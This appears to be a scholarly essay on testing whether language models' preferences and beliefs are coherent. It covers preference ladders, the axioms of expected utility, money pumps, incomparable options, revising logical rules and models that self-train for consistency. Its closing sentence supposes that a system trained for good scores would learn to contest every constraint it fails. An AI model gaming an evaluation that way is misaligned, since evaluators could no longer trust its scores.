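In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a good fit to a fixed set of choices shows much. They argue that a model that really prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions might range from receiving a poor-quality generator to receiving an excellent one.

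They then compared each of the seven steps with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, in 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, and the model passes if they never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders, each model produces 3,000 such curves. The table shows how many curves passed for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

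| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but it made little difference to Nemotron and made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than Mini both with and without reasoning, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

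The constraint depends on the order of the steps. Ajayi and colleagues started with 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed an audit by another model, GPT-5.5. The audit's criteria included that GPT-5.5 prefer the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven shuffled steps in the right order. A model that consistently disagreed with GPT-5.5 about which policies are better would produce falling curves and fail. This could matter because 29 of the ladders concern American politics, but the tested models mostly agreed with the order. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the higher step in 99% of direct comparisons, so when its win rates fall, its choices usually conflict with its own ranking of the steps.

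A flat curve also passes, and sometimes it should, because someone might reasonably prefer ending a disease to any generator. But this means a model can score well while hardly responding to the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passing curves and the lowest share with a statistically reliable upward trend (58%). Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat.

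### Testing the axioms separately

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested the standard axioms of expected utility theory one at a time. For transitivity, models compared three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death. For completeness, models answered each question in both orders and could choose "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Answers like "incomparable" and choices that changed with the order counted as violations. Models that reasoned before answering complied more with the axioms. For the two axioms about gambles, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their money, so those tests partly measure how well a model follows that instruction.

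Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models, none of which reasoned first, to choose between investment portfolios. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with 20%. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for several models, and every model consistently preferred portfolios with a higher return and less risk. The models were much worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other, sometimes greatly.

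Buchanan and Foster define completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758, because about a quarter of its probability went to other replies. Starting the reply with an asterisk would lower a model's score just as answering "I can't compare these" would. A model that always picks "A" gets a perfect score on this measure. The studies treat that habit differently, as the table shows.

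| Study | Permitted answers | What always picking the first option counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A or B | Indifference |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A or B | A 50% win rate at every step |
| Tak and colleagues | A, B or Indifferent | A violation of completeness |
| Buchanan and Foster | A or B | A violation of reflexivity if the portfolios are identical; otherwise they average it out |

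(Reflexivity here means treating identical options alike.)

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in how many results must be consistent at once. A model choosing by coin toss would avoid a cycle among three options 75% of the time. On a ladder, seven win rates from 20 coin tosses each would rise or stay level at every step only about once in 560 attempts. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on sets of three and still fail often on longer sequences. As a rough illustration, the utilities fitted in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted 94.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's held-back choices. If each of seven answers independently had a 94.3% chance of matching the fitted utilities, all seven would match only 66% of the time, which is not far from the 54% and 74% of curves that Mini passed on the ladders.

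The definition of transitivity also matters when answers vary. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairings of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They used six levels of severity and two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets across the five models, and judged each set by three definitions of transitivity.

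| Definition | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking matches at least half of the probability in every pair | 60% |
| High certainty | One ranking matches at least 90% of the probability in every pair | 13% |
| Random utility | The choices could come from switching at random among several rankings | 22% |

A model can fail the last definition and pass the first, or the reverse. *The Staircase of Ethics (2025)* gives an example of what it describes as a cycle in several models' values. They chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but tradition over stimulation only 50% of the time. Those figures fit the random-utility definition exactly. A chooser would produce them by using three transitive rankings at random:

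- tradition, conformity, stimulation (50% of the time)
- conformity, stimulation, tradition (30%)
- stimulation, tradition, conformity (20%)

An evaluator who expects one fixed ranking will call this chooser incoherent, but it never uses an intransitive ranking.

Averaging answers can also hide inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and presentation order, four of the five models satisfied both the weak-utility and random-utility definitions. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had failed the random-utility definition on all 12 of its separate sets. Averaging moves probabilities towards 50%, where that definition is easier to satisfy. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over order. This makes sense if a model that favours one letter is indifferent between the options, but it may also have made the models look more consistent than their separate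 answers were.

### Money pumps

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which resembles a Dutch book for preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Athens, Athens to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome, each by more than $10. She holds a ticket to Rome. A dealer charges her $10 to swap it for a ticket to Lisbon, $10 to swap Lisbon for Athens, and $10 to swap Athens for Rome. She preferred each new ticket to the one she gave up, but she ends with her original ticket and $30 less.

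A traveller who foresaw all three trades could stop early. If she refuses the second, she keeps the Lisbon ticket and has spent $10, which she prefers to having the Rome ticket and being $30 poorer. Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) Andrews recommends, defends transitivity with a pump that also works on people with foresight. In his version, the dealer announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the dealing. The traveller works out what she will do by starting with the last offer.

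| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: swap Rome for Lisbon, free | Lisbon | Rome | Accept |
| Second: swap Rome for Athens, free | Athens | Lisbon, because she will accept the last offer | Accept |
| First: pay $10 to hear no more offers | Rome, $10 poorer | Athens, because she will accept the second offer | Accept |

She pays $10 to keep her ticket to Rome, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing everything.

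This argument assumes that she can't decide at the start to refuse every offer and then do it. Gustafsson's supporters will ask why she would keep to that plan at the last offer, when she prefers Lisbon to Rome and can have Lisbon for free. An opponent can answer that she has a good reason to keep to it, since people who abandon such plans lose money. The pump shows that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money if she always chooses by her current preferences, but it doesn't show that rational people must choose that way.

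The practical case is simpler for some AI systems. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trading partner could use a model's cyclic choices to take money from whoever delegated the decisions. A model that handles each trade in a separate session can't carry a plan from one trade to the next, so a defence based on planning doesn't help its owner.

### Chains of small trade-offs

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity even for careful judgements about what is better. Their examples use long chains of small trade-offs. Suppose one option is a year of severe pain, and the next is pain that is 10% milder but lasts twice as long. Most people would say the second is worse. After 30 such steps, the pain is about 4% as intense as it was at first but lasts about a billion years. If each option is worse than the one before, transitivity implies that the last is worse than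 the first. Yet many people judge that a year of severe pain is worse than a very mild ache of any length.

Defenders of transitivity have to give up one of these judgements. If they measure badness by multiplying intensity by duration, it grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, and they must accept that the billion-year ache is far worse than the year of severe pain. If they deny that every step makes things worse, they have to say where in the chain doubling the duration stops outweighing a 10% drop in intensity. Both answers are uncomfortable, although our intuitions about a billion years of anything may not be reliable. Temkin's explanation is that what matters depends on which options are compared, with duration deciding between neighbouring options and the kind of pain deciding between the two ends. If he is right, no single number represents how bad each option is.

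Temkin's view conflicts with Wasson and colleagues' argument that if a model's choices fit no ranking, evaluators can't credit it with weighing moral values. Temkin could reply that someone might weigh the values in every pair carefully and still end up with a cycle. But careful weighing would justify little of what Wasson and colleagues observed. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the model's ranking or the way it violated transitivity, and no theory of value makes that order relevant. Temkin's objection also mostly doesn't apply to the ladders that Ajayi and colleagues use, because each ladder varies a single property instead of trading one against another.

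### Options that remain incomparable

Completeness has more critics than transitivity. In a case like those Caspar Hare discusses in *Take the Sugar* (2010), someone can save either a jewelled egg or a wedding album from a fire, and has no preference between them. Suppose that saving the egg also brings them $1. They would rather have the egg and the dollar than the egg alone, but they still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. If they valued the egg and the album exactly equally, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. So their preferences are incomplete, which seems quite reasonable.

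Tak and colleagues leave this person no acceptable answer. Answering "Incomparable" violates completeness. Answering "Indifferent" both times implies that the egg alone is at least as good as the album, and that the album is at least as good as the egg with the dollar. By transitivity, the egg alone would then be at least as good as the egg with the dollar, which the person denies.

The same idea suggests a better test of GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues changed the amount by thousands of dollars, and a change that large could produce a clear choice whether the options had been equal or incomparable. An evaluator could offer $3,100 instead. A model that had been indifferent should now take the money. If GPT-4o still answered "A" with the options in either order, that would suggest incomparability, or perhaps just a preference for the letter A.

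Incomplete preferences can also seem open to a money pump. The person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, having no preference between them, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing $1 overall. But Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows agents must have complete preferences to avoid such losses. Money-pump arguments, he explains, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false, so their conclusions are not theorems. The argument here assumes that the person ignores what they have already given up. They could instead follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. They would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up.

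Critics can object that the person's choice between the album and the egg now depends on the past as well as on what each option offers. That is unusual, but it leaves the person no worse off and doesn't require them to rank the two. The rule does require memory, so a model that makes the two swaps in separate sessions could lose the dollar. Its owner might therefore want it to have complete preferences, or at least a fixed habit for choosing between incomparable options, even if rationality requires neither.

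Whether someone with incomplete preferences would fail the ladder test depends on such habits. Suppose a model considers the bottom two steps of a ladder worse than a comparison statement, the top two better, and the middle three incomparable with it. These preferences satisfy the principle behind the test, because every improvement on a preferred option is also preferred. The win rates are 0 for the bottom two steps and 1 for the top two, so the result depends on the win rates for the middle three.

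| How the model chooses between incomparable options | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Always picks the first option listed | 100% |
| Always picks the comparison statement | 100% |
| Picks arbitrarily at each step and repeats that choice in all 20 trials | 50% |
| Tosses a coin in every trial | 24% |

A model with complete preferences would pass even if it chose at random when indifferent. It prefers each step to the one below, so it can be indifferent between the comparison statement and at most one step. The curve still rises whatever the win rate at that step.

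The score can therefore penalise incomplete preferences, although Ajayi and colleagues meant to test something else. The arbitrary but repeated choices in the third row are probably the most relevant, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt nearly identical. An evaluator could reduce the problem by adding "I can't compare these" as an answer. The score would then penalise only cases in which a model prefers a lower step to the comparison statement but prefers the statement to a higher step. Models might use that answer to avoid hard questions, so the evaluator would have to report how often they gave it.

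### Choosing a system of axioms

Andrews proposes a more explicit way to design such tests in the paper whose betting score he and Sarkar apply to forecasts. He starts from representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if it could have come from pursuing some well-defined objective. De Finetti's theorem is one example, with a probability distribution in place of the objective. For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices from a budget.

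Suppose a model has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea.

| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |

On each day the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so its Monday purchase suggests that it prefers Monday's basket, and its Tuesday purchase suggests that it prefers Tuesday's. No utility function that values extra coffee or tea can explain both choices. Afriat's theorem extends this test to any number of purchases, which fit some utility function of this kind exactly when they contain no such conflict, directly or through a chain of purchases.

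One common score is the fraction to which the evaluator must shrink the budgets in these comparisons before the conflict disappears. Here that fraction is 80%, so the model scores 0.8 out of 1. Another score measures the money an adversary could extract. The model spent $20 on six coffees and six teas, but would have spent only $16 if it had bought each basket on the other day. According to Andrews, an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the first measure, but the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave the model few chances to make inconsistent choices.

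As with the probability axioms, a model that passes can't fail any further test of the same standard on the same choices. But the standard treats every purchase as evidence of a preference. A buyer might find the two baskets incomparable, even when one comes with an extra $2. That buyer might choose as the model did without having contradictory preferences. The buyer has still wasted $4 over the two days, which is a practical reason to want different choices.

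Andrews acknowledges that evaluators have to decide which theorem to use. "The choice of axiom system matters," he writes, and he notes that full expected utility theory rules out caution about unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urn. Weaker systems allow this caution, which some people might want in an AI system. He also notes that some researchers dispute whether theories of rational choice are the right basis for judging language models at all.

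An explicit list of axioms answers the complaint that evaluators bring in their rules unannounced. It doesn't give a reason for choosing one over another, though, and the expected-utility systems that Andrews lists, including those that allow caution about unknown probabilities, all assume complete and transitive preferences. Economists have also proved representation theorems for incomplete preferences, where one option counts as better only if every utility function in a set ranks it higher. One function might give the egg 10 and the album 8, and another the reverse, with the extra dollar adding 0.1 in each case. Both functions then rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, but only the first ranks either of them above the album.

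An evaluator who adopted this standard would treat Hare's chooser fairly but would learn much less from forced choices. Any single choice between two incomparable options is permissible, so many apparent conflicts would no longer count as violations. In general, weakening the axioms lets more models pass, and an evaluator who weakened them far enough would have no test left. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to stop at a particular point. The wasted $4 is a good reason when testing a model that buys supplies. It is a weaker reason in a test of moral judgements, where nobody is trading and Temkin's examples are most persuasive.

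## Whether the constraints can themselves be revised for coherence

An evaluator who decides how many axioms to impose based on a test's purpose already treats the axioms as negotiable. A coherentist can use this to answer the charge that the justification for a constraint lies outside the answers under test. The coherentist agrees that it does, but places it in a wider system of beliefs that includes the constraint itself. The evaluator can give up the constraint if the rest of the system would fit together better without it. On this view, evaluators hold constraints fixed during a test without treating them as foundations in the epistemologist's sense.

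### Rules as members of the system

Quine gave the best-known statement of this view in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He compares human knowledge to a field of force that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the system, people must change some beliefs, but they have a lot of choice about which. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and walks down it without seeing any, will normally drop the belief. But they could keep it by supposing that they hallucinated, or even by changing the laws of logic that connect the belief with what they saw. Quine calls these laws "simply certain further statements of the system". We usually leave them alone because we prefer to disturb the system as little as possible. But he mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, and sees no difference in principle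 between that change and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

Philosophers now call this view anti-exceptionalism about logic. *Making Exceptions* (2021) quotes a summary by one of the view's defenders, Ole Hjortland: "Logic isn't special."

Nelson Goodman gave a matching account of justification, which the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes from his book *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. On his account, we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rules and inferences justify each other once we bring them into agreement, and Goodman considered this circle virtuous. The method later became known as reflective equilibrium, and John Rawls made it famous in ethics.

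Logicians have revised rules in roughly this way. Woods (2018), in *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, mentions the rule that "all Fs are Gs" implies that there are some Fs, which logicians gradually gave up. By that rule, a sign saying that all trespassers will be prosecuted would imply that someone will trespass. Evaluators make similar adjustments. An evaluator who learns that an election may never take place can loosen "the two answers must sum to 1" to "at most 1". The rule can also lead an evaluator to revise a judgment. Answers of 0.6 and 0.6, for example, might seem natural until the evaluator notices that they sum to more than 1.

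Not every coherentist would accept this reply. BonJour exempted a priori beliefs, such as the laws of logic, from his coherentism, with good reason. Logical consistency was the first of his criteria for coherence, so if coherence alone justified the laws of logic, their justification would depend on a standard that they help define. An evaluator who follows BonJour can be a coherentist about forecasts but has to justify the constraints in some other way.

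### The tortoise

Lewis Carroll's dialogue of 1895 raises a different problem for the idea that logical laws are further statements of the system. The tortoise in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise does not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise accepts that as well. When the narrator returns much later, the two have reached a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

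A stubborn developer could treat an evaluator the same way. The developer accepts that the model answered 0.5 and 0.7, and that the answers to such a pair ought to sum to 1, but does not accept that the model made a mistake. The evaluator could add to the benchmark's documentation that a model makes a mistake whenever its answers ought to sum to 1 and don't. The developer can accept that too and still not accept that this model made a mistake.

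Carroll doesn't state a moral, but readers usually conclude that a rule of inference can't just be another premise, because at some point somebody has to infer something. Quine's picture is therefore incomplete, because revising a system of statements also takes habits of reasoning. People can still change those habits, as logicians did when they gave up the rule about trespassers, and a programmer can rewrite the rules that a benchmark's code applies.

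Saul Kripke argued that adopting a *new* rule is harder. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) describe this "adoption problem", people can't adopt a rule unless they can already infer with it, in which case they don't need to adopt it. Suppose someone never draws conclusions about particular cases from general statements. Telling them that whatever is true of everything is true of each thing won't help, because they would have to apply that general statement to a particular case. Cohnitz and Nicolai reply that the problem doesn't affect every rule, and doesn't affect the rules that matter in debates about revising logic. Dropping a rule also seems easier than adopting one, since someone who gives up excluded middle only has to stop relying on it.

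### Weighing a change of logic

We need logic to check whether a system of beliefs is coherent, because we have to work out what the beliefs imply. Crispin Wright used this point against Quine in 1986 and, according to Woods, concluded that we must treat at least some logic as a priori and fixed when we revise the rest.

Woods develops the objection by counting the available repairs. His argument can be applied to an evaluator whose rule condemns answers of 0.4 to "Patchy is red" and 0.4 to "Patchy is not red", although the evaluator finds these answers reasonable for a borderline colour. There are four ways to remove the tension:

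1. Change the rule so that it allows the answers.
2. Decide that the answers are unreasonable after all.
3. Keep the rule but deny that it condemns the answers.
4. Admit that the rule condemns the answers but deny that this conflicts with finding them reasonable.

Goodman had the first two repairs in mind. The other two look like cheating, and Woods compares someone who makes them to a plumber who watches a puddle grow under a leaking pipe and insists that the pipe is fine. But these repairs revise beliefs about what a rule implies or about what conflicts with what, and those are beliefs about logic. If all beliefs about logic are open to revision and coherence is the only goal, nothing rules out the last two repairs. They even look like smaller changes than the first two, because they leave both the rule and the judgement in place.

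Woods argues that the obvious objection, that such repairs are ad hoc, would not stop a determined reviser. Whether a change is ad hoc depends on what else it helps to explain, which depends on what implies what, so the reviser could adjust that verdict too. Woods also considers protecting the most obvious inferences from revision, but points out that fallacies can seem obvious even to experts.

Woods describes another difficulty in *Logical Partisanhood*, which arises when we compare whole logics instead of repairing one a piece at a time. Each of two logics can give its users reason to switch to the other. Suppose we want a logic that proves a lot of mathematics and gives informative proofs. Someone who uses classical logic might be able to show that a weaker logic proves all the mathematics they need, and does so more informatively, so they switch. But the weaker logic might be too weak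 to reproduce that demonstration. If so, they can no longer show that it proves enough, which gives them reason to return to classical logic, where they can again show that the weaker logic is better.

Woods proposes that we change our logic only if the change is no worse than staying put by the standards of both the old logic and the new one. This rule prevents the cycle. It also rules out the plumber's change of standard, if we count ad hoc changes as a serious fault, because the pipe still leaks by the old standard. The rule doesn't permanently protect any logical law. Woods admits that the resulting method is hardly recognisable as reflective equilibrium.

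Other philosophers think Wright asked for too much. Woods credits Arif Ahmed, among others, with the point that a law is revisable if it would be reasonable to give it up in *some* situation. Matsusaka (1996), in *メタ論理的言明は改訂不可能か* ("Are metalogical statements unrevisable?"), objects that even if one test presupposes a certain statement about logic, it doesn't follow that every test does.

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the Adoption Problem and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that anti-exceptionalism can't be true of all logic because of the role reasoning plays in revising theories. A natural candidate for an exception is the step from "if a rule has this defect, we should drop it" and "this rule has the defect" to "we should drop this rule". A reasoned revision that doesn't use something like this step is hard to imagine, although even this step can fail in Priest's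 LP. According to Georg Brun, Stewart Shapiro similarly argued that reflective equilibrium can support rival logics only if we accept that logic has a "core".

If there is such a core, it probably doesn't include the constraints that cause trouble for evaluators. People can reject excluded middle, single-number credences or complete preferences and still infer that they should drop a defective rule.

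### Relying on logic without justifying it first

Another response is to deny that anyone has to justify logic before using it. This is easier to accept after seeing the problems with justifying logic directly. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, discusses Susan Haack's 1976 argument that we can't justify the principles of deduction. Any argument for a rule of inference has to use some rule, and if it may use the rule it defends, the same kind of argument can be given for bad rules. For example, it is a fallacy to infer A from "if A, then B" and B. Someone who accepts this rule could argue that if it is reliable, it will sometimes lead to true conclusions; it does sometimes lead to true conclusions; so it is reliable. This argument commits the same fallacy, but anyone who accepts the rule would also accept the argument.

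Huber thinks we can avoid circularity by using deduction to justify induction for one purpose and induction to justify deduction for another. He doesn't claim this justifies the two together, so someone who doubts both at once still has no answer.

Haack later defended "foundherentism", a mixture of foundationalism and coherentism, in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993). She compares beliefs to the entries in a crossword. An entry gets some support from its clue and more from the entries that cross it, and a solver can rub out any of them. Haack meant this as an account of empirical beliefs, with experience providing the clues, but it also suits the way evaluators treat their constraints. The negation rule seems right by itself, and it fits with arguments about betting, accuracy and users' losses. That would explain why nobody drops it when it fails to predict accuracy on one set of news questions.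 But a crossword has rules, such as one letter to a square, and solvers don't revise those to make an entry fit.

Wright defends the idea of entitlement in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004). He argues that people may rely on a presupposition of an inquiry without any evidence for it if they have no sufficient reason to doubt it and if any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

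The conditions separate the constraints sensibly. An evaluator is plausibly entitled to assume that a question with clear resolution rules will resolve to yes or no, and not both. The evaluator isn't entitled to assume that preferences must be complete, because the choice between the jewelled egg and the wedding album is a reason to doubt it. Nor is the evaluator entitled to assume that a felony always counts for more than a misdemeanour in a bail decision. But appealing to entitlement concedes much of the charge, because entitlement is a warrant that doesn't come from other beliefs, which makes an entitled assumption very similar to a basic belief. The assumption can still be revised, since the entitlement ends when somebody finds a good reason to doubt it.

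### A model that trains on its own arguments

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) built a version of Goodman's method into the training of language models. They invented a simple language with 200 names and two relations, R and S, which we can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than" among tennis players. Simulated authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of the players, wrote short texts containing arguments such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, a is taller than c". The researchers trained 120 small models from scratch, each on the texts of a group of 5, 15 or 25 authors. To measure a model's belief, they blanked out the relation in a sentence and recorded the probability the model assigned to R.

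As in Dragonevskiy's example of two authors who disagree, consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model. Here, three authors rank three players differently.

| Claim | Author 1: A, B, C | Author 2: B, C, A | Author 3: C, A, B | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is taller than B | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| B is taller than C | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| C is taller than A | No | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |

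A model whose beliefs match the last column gives each claim a probability above one half, although the three can't all be true. Betz and Richardson found that the models' beliefs followed the authors' votes, at least where most authors had expressed an opinion. Some models violated up to one in five of the transitivity constraints.

The models then went through 600 rounds of self-training. In each round, the model wrote five texts starting from each of 200 claims it strongly believed. The procedure kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring texts, blanked out the relations, and trained the model to fill them in. Because the model had learned to write arguments, its texts often spelled out consequences of its beliefs. Sometimes it wrote down a consequence it had considered unlikely, and training on that sentence made it more confident in the consequence.

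Self-training greatly reduced the violations. For one group of models, trained on 15 authors who disagreed widely and could express only some of their beliefs, the violation rate fell from about 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the authors' original texts had no comparable effect. The models' beliefs moved back towards 0 and 1 as self-training went on, so the models didn't become consistent just by becoming noncommittal. But nobody can tell whether the beliefs became more accurate, because the experiment has no true ranking to compare them with.

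Betz and Richardson define the model's language, L, by four rules of inference, including transitivity. The model can't dispute these rules because, as they note, the rules are "not expressible in L itself". Every sentence in L relates one named player to another, so L can express the denial that a is taller than c, but not the claim that transitivity is false. The model also can't fail the negation check, because the researchers stipulate that the probabilities of R and S in the same blank sum to 1.

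On the other hand, the researchers didn't program consistency into self-training as a goal. The model picked up transitivity as a habit from the authors' arguments, and Carroll's dialogue suggests that at some point a rule has to be followed out of habit. Training could presumably weaken this habit too. If it did, the researchers would record more violations and conclude that the model had got worse. This is only half of Goodman's method, because judgements are revised to fit the rules but can't lead anyone to revise the rules.

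The other half would matter if R meant "usually beats". Tennis player A may usually beat B, B may usually beat C, and C may usually beat A, because a style that works against one opponent may not work against another. A model that believed this could be right, but the score would count its beliefs as a violation. If the model had learned to write transitive arguments, self-training would also make its beliefs less accurate.

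Betz and Richardson also had a choice of how to measure inconsistency, and they took their measure from fuzzy logic, a theory of degrees of truth. It requires that when three claims can't all be true, the two lowest degrees of belief sum to at most 1. One of their examples of a violation is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, where the two lowest exceed that limit by 0.2. But the probability axioms require only that all three credences sum to at most 2, as these do. Someone could arrive at them by giving the rankings of the three authors in the table probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The 2/3 share of the authors' votes that each claim received is coherent for the same reason, so a bettor couldn't make a guaranteed profit from a model that reproduced those shares exactly.

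In a 2023 follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson added measures of probabilistic coherence and found that self-training improved these as well. As in the earlier work, the rules of the language could not be stated in the language itself.

### Letting a language model judge the conflicts

Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, use a language model for part of the evaluation. It rates each pair of claims 1 if they are consistent, −1 if they are inconsistent, and 0 if they are unrelated. These ratings form a coherence graph, with claims as points and ratings as the lines between them. A program then divides the claims into those to accept and those to reject. The score of a division is the number of inconsistent pairs it separates minus the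 number of consistent pairs it separates. The philosopher Paul Thagard and others had developed this approach earlier, but researchers nearly always built the graphs by hand.

A small example uses three of the nine claims in one of Huntsman and Thomas's illustrations: The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands, Amsterdam is the capital, and parliament is in The Hague. The judge rates the two claims about the capital as inconsistent, and rates "The Hague is the capital" as consistent with parliament being there. Its rating of "Amsterdam is the capital" with "parliament is in The Hague" depends on whether it treats sitting in the capital as a requirement for a parliament.

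| Claim separated from the other two | Score if Amsterdam as capital conflicts with parliament in The Hague | Score if they are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (all three on one side) | 0 | 0 |
| The Hague is the capital | 0 | 0 |
| Amsterdam is the capital | 2 | 0 |
| Parliament is in The Hague | 0 | −2 |

A judge who thinks the last pair conflicts gets one best division, which separates Amsterdam's claim from the other two. The score doesn't determine which side to accept, so the program needs a further rule, such as favouring direct observations or the more coherent side. The second rule would wrongly accept The Hague as the capital. Parliament sits there, but the capital is Amsterdam. A judge who knows this gets a three-way tie, and one of the tied divisions puts both claims about the capital on the same side. In the full illustration with nine claims, every best division accepts The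 Hague as the capital, and one that accepts Amsterdam scores slightly lower.

This system still contains the constraint, partly in the judge's ratings and partly in the score, which penalizes accepting a contradiction but lets other considerations outweigh the penalty. The law of contradiction is thus easier to override here than in any of the consistency checks.

The score also assumes that every conflict is between two claims. "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A" can't all be true, but any two of them can. A careful judge therefore returns 1 for every pair, and the best division keeps all three together. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that the method can't represent such cases, and sketch an extension to larger groups of claims.

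To test possible judges, they generated 76 graphs, wrote sentences to match each one, and asked language models to recover the graph. The best models did well when few of the claims were related. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, averaged 0.90 out of 1 on those graphs and 0.69 on graphs where most claims were related. The prompt specified that each property obeys "P XOR !P", meaning that either the property or its negation holds, but not both. It also set a cut-off of 0.5, below which a property counts as absent. These instructions don't allow borderline cases like Patchy, so a model that treated a case as borderline would score lower.

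In one case study, however, a model corrected a constraint. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had to decide whether an aircraft taking off from an Iranian airfield was an airliner or an F-14 preparing to attack. He shot it down, and it turned out to be an airliner. Thagard later drew a coherence graph of the decision by hand, and Huntsman and Thomas asked ChatGPT 4 to rate the same 36 pairs of claims. Thagard's graph treated "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off" as conflicting, but the model correctly rated them consistent.

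Huntsman and Thomas sided with the model on each of the four largest disagreements and called its performance superhuman. "Superhuman" is a strong word for a comparison with one person's graph, especially since they settled the disagreements themselves, by "introspection and common sense". Still, the model contradicted a rule that a person had written, and other people agreed that the rule was wrong. They could agree because they relied on their own sense of what conflicts, which they weren't testing.

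### What a revisable evaluation would need

An evaluator could plan for such corrections. This would require several candidate sets of constraints, a way for the tested system to contest a constraint, and a rule for choosing among the sets.

Candidate sets of constraints are easy to find. For example, an evaluator can score the same pair of answers under "sum to exactly 1" and under "sum to at most 1", or score the same choices with and without completeness. To contest a constraint, a system must be able to answer that a question has no yes-or-no answer, that it can't compare two options, or that two questions aren't equivalent. Most tests don't allow these answers because they demand a number or a letter. A forecaster allowed to answer this way could have pointed out that "casualties" include the wounded.

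The hard part is finding a rule for deciding when to revise the constraints. If an evaluator adopted whichever constraints made the system's answers most coherent, the weakest constraints would always win or tie. When the evaluator adds an admissible outcome, the bettor has to make money in that outcome too, so the guaranteed profit can fall but not rise. Once the admissible outcomes include both gaps and gluts, no pair of answers can fail the negation check. The evaluator therefore has to value strong constraints as well as coherent answers, and decide how to trade one off against the other. A system trained to get good scores would also learn to contest every constraint it fails.

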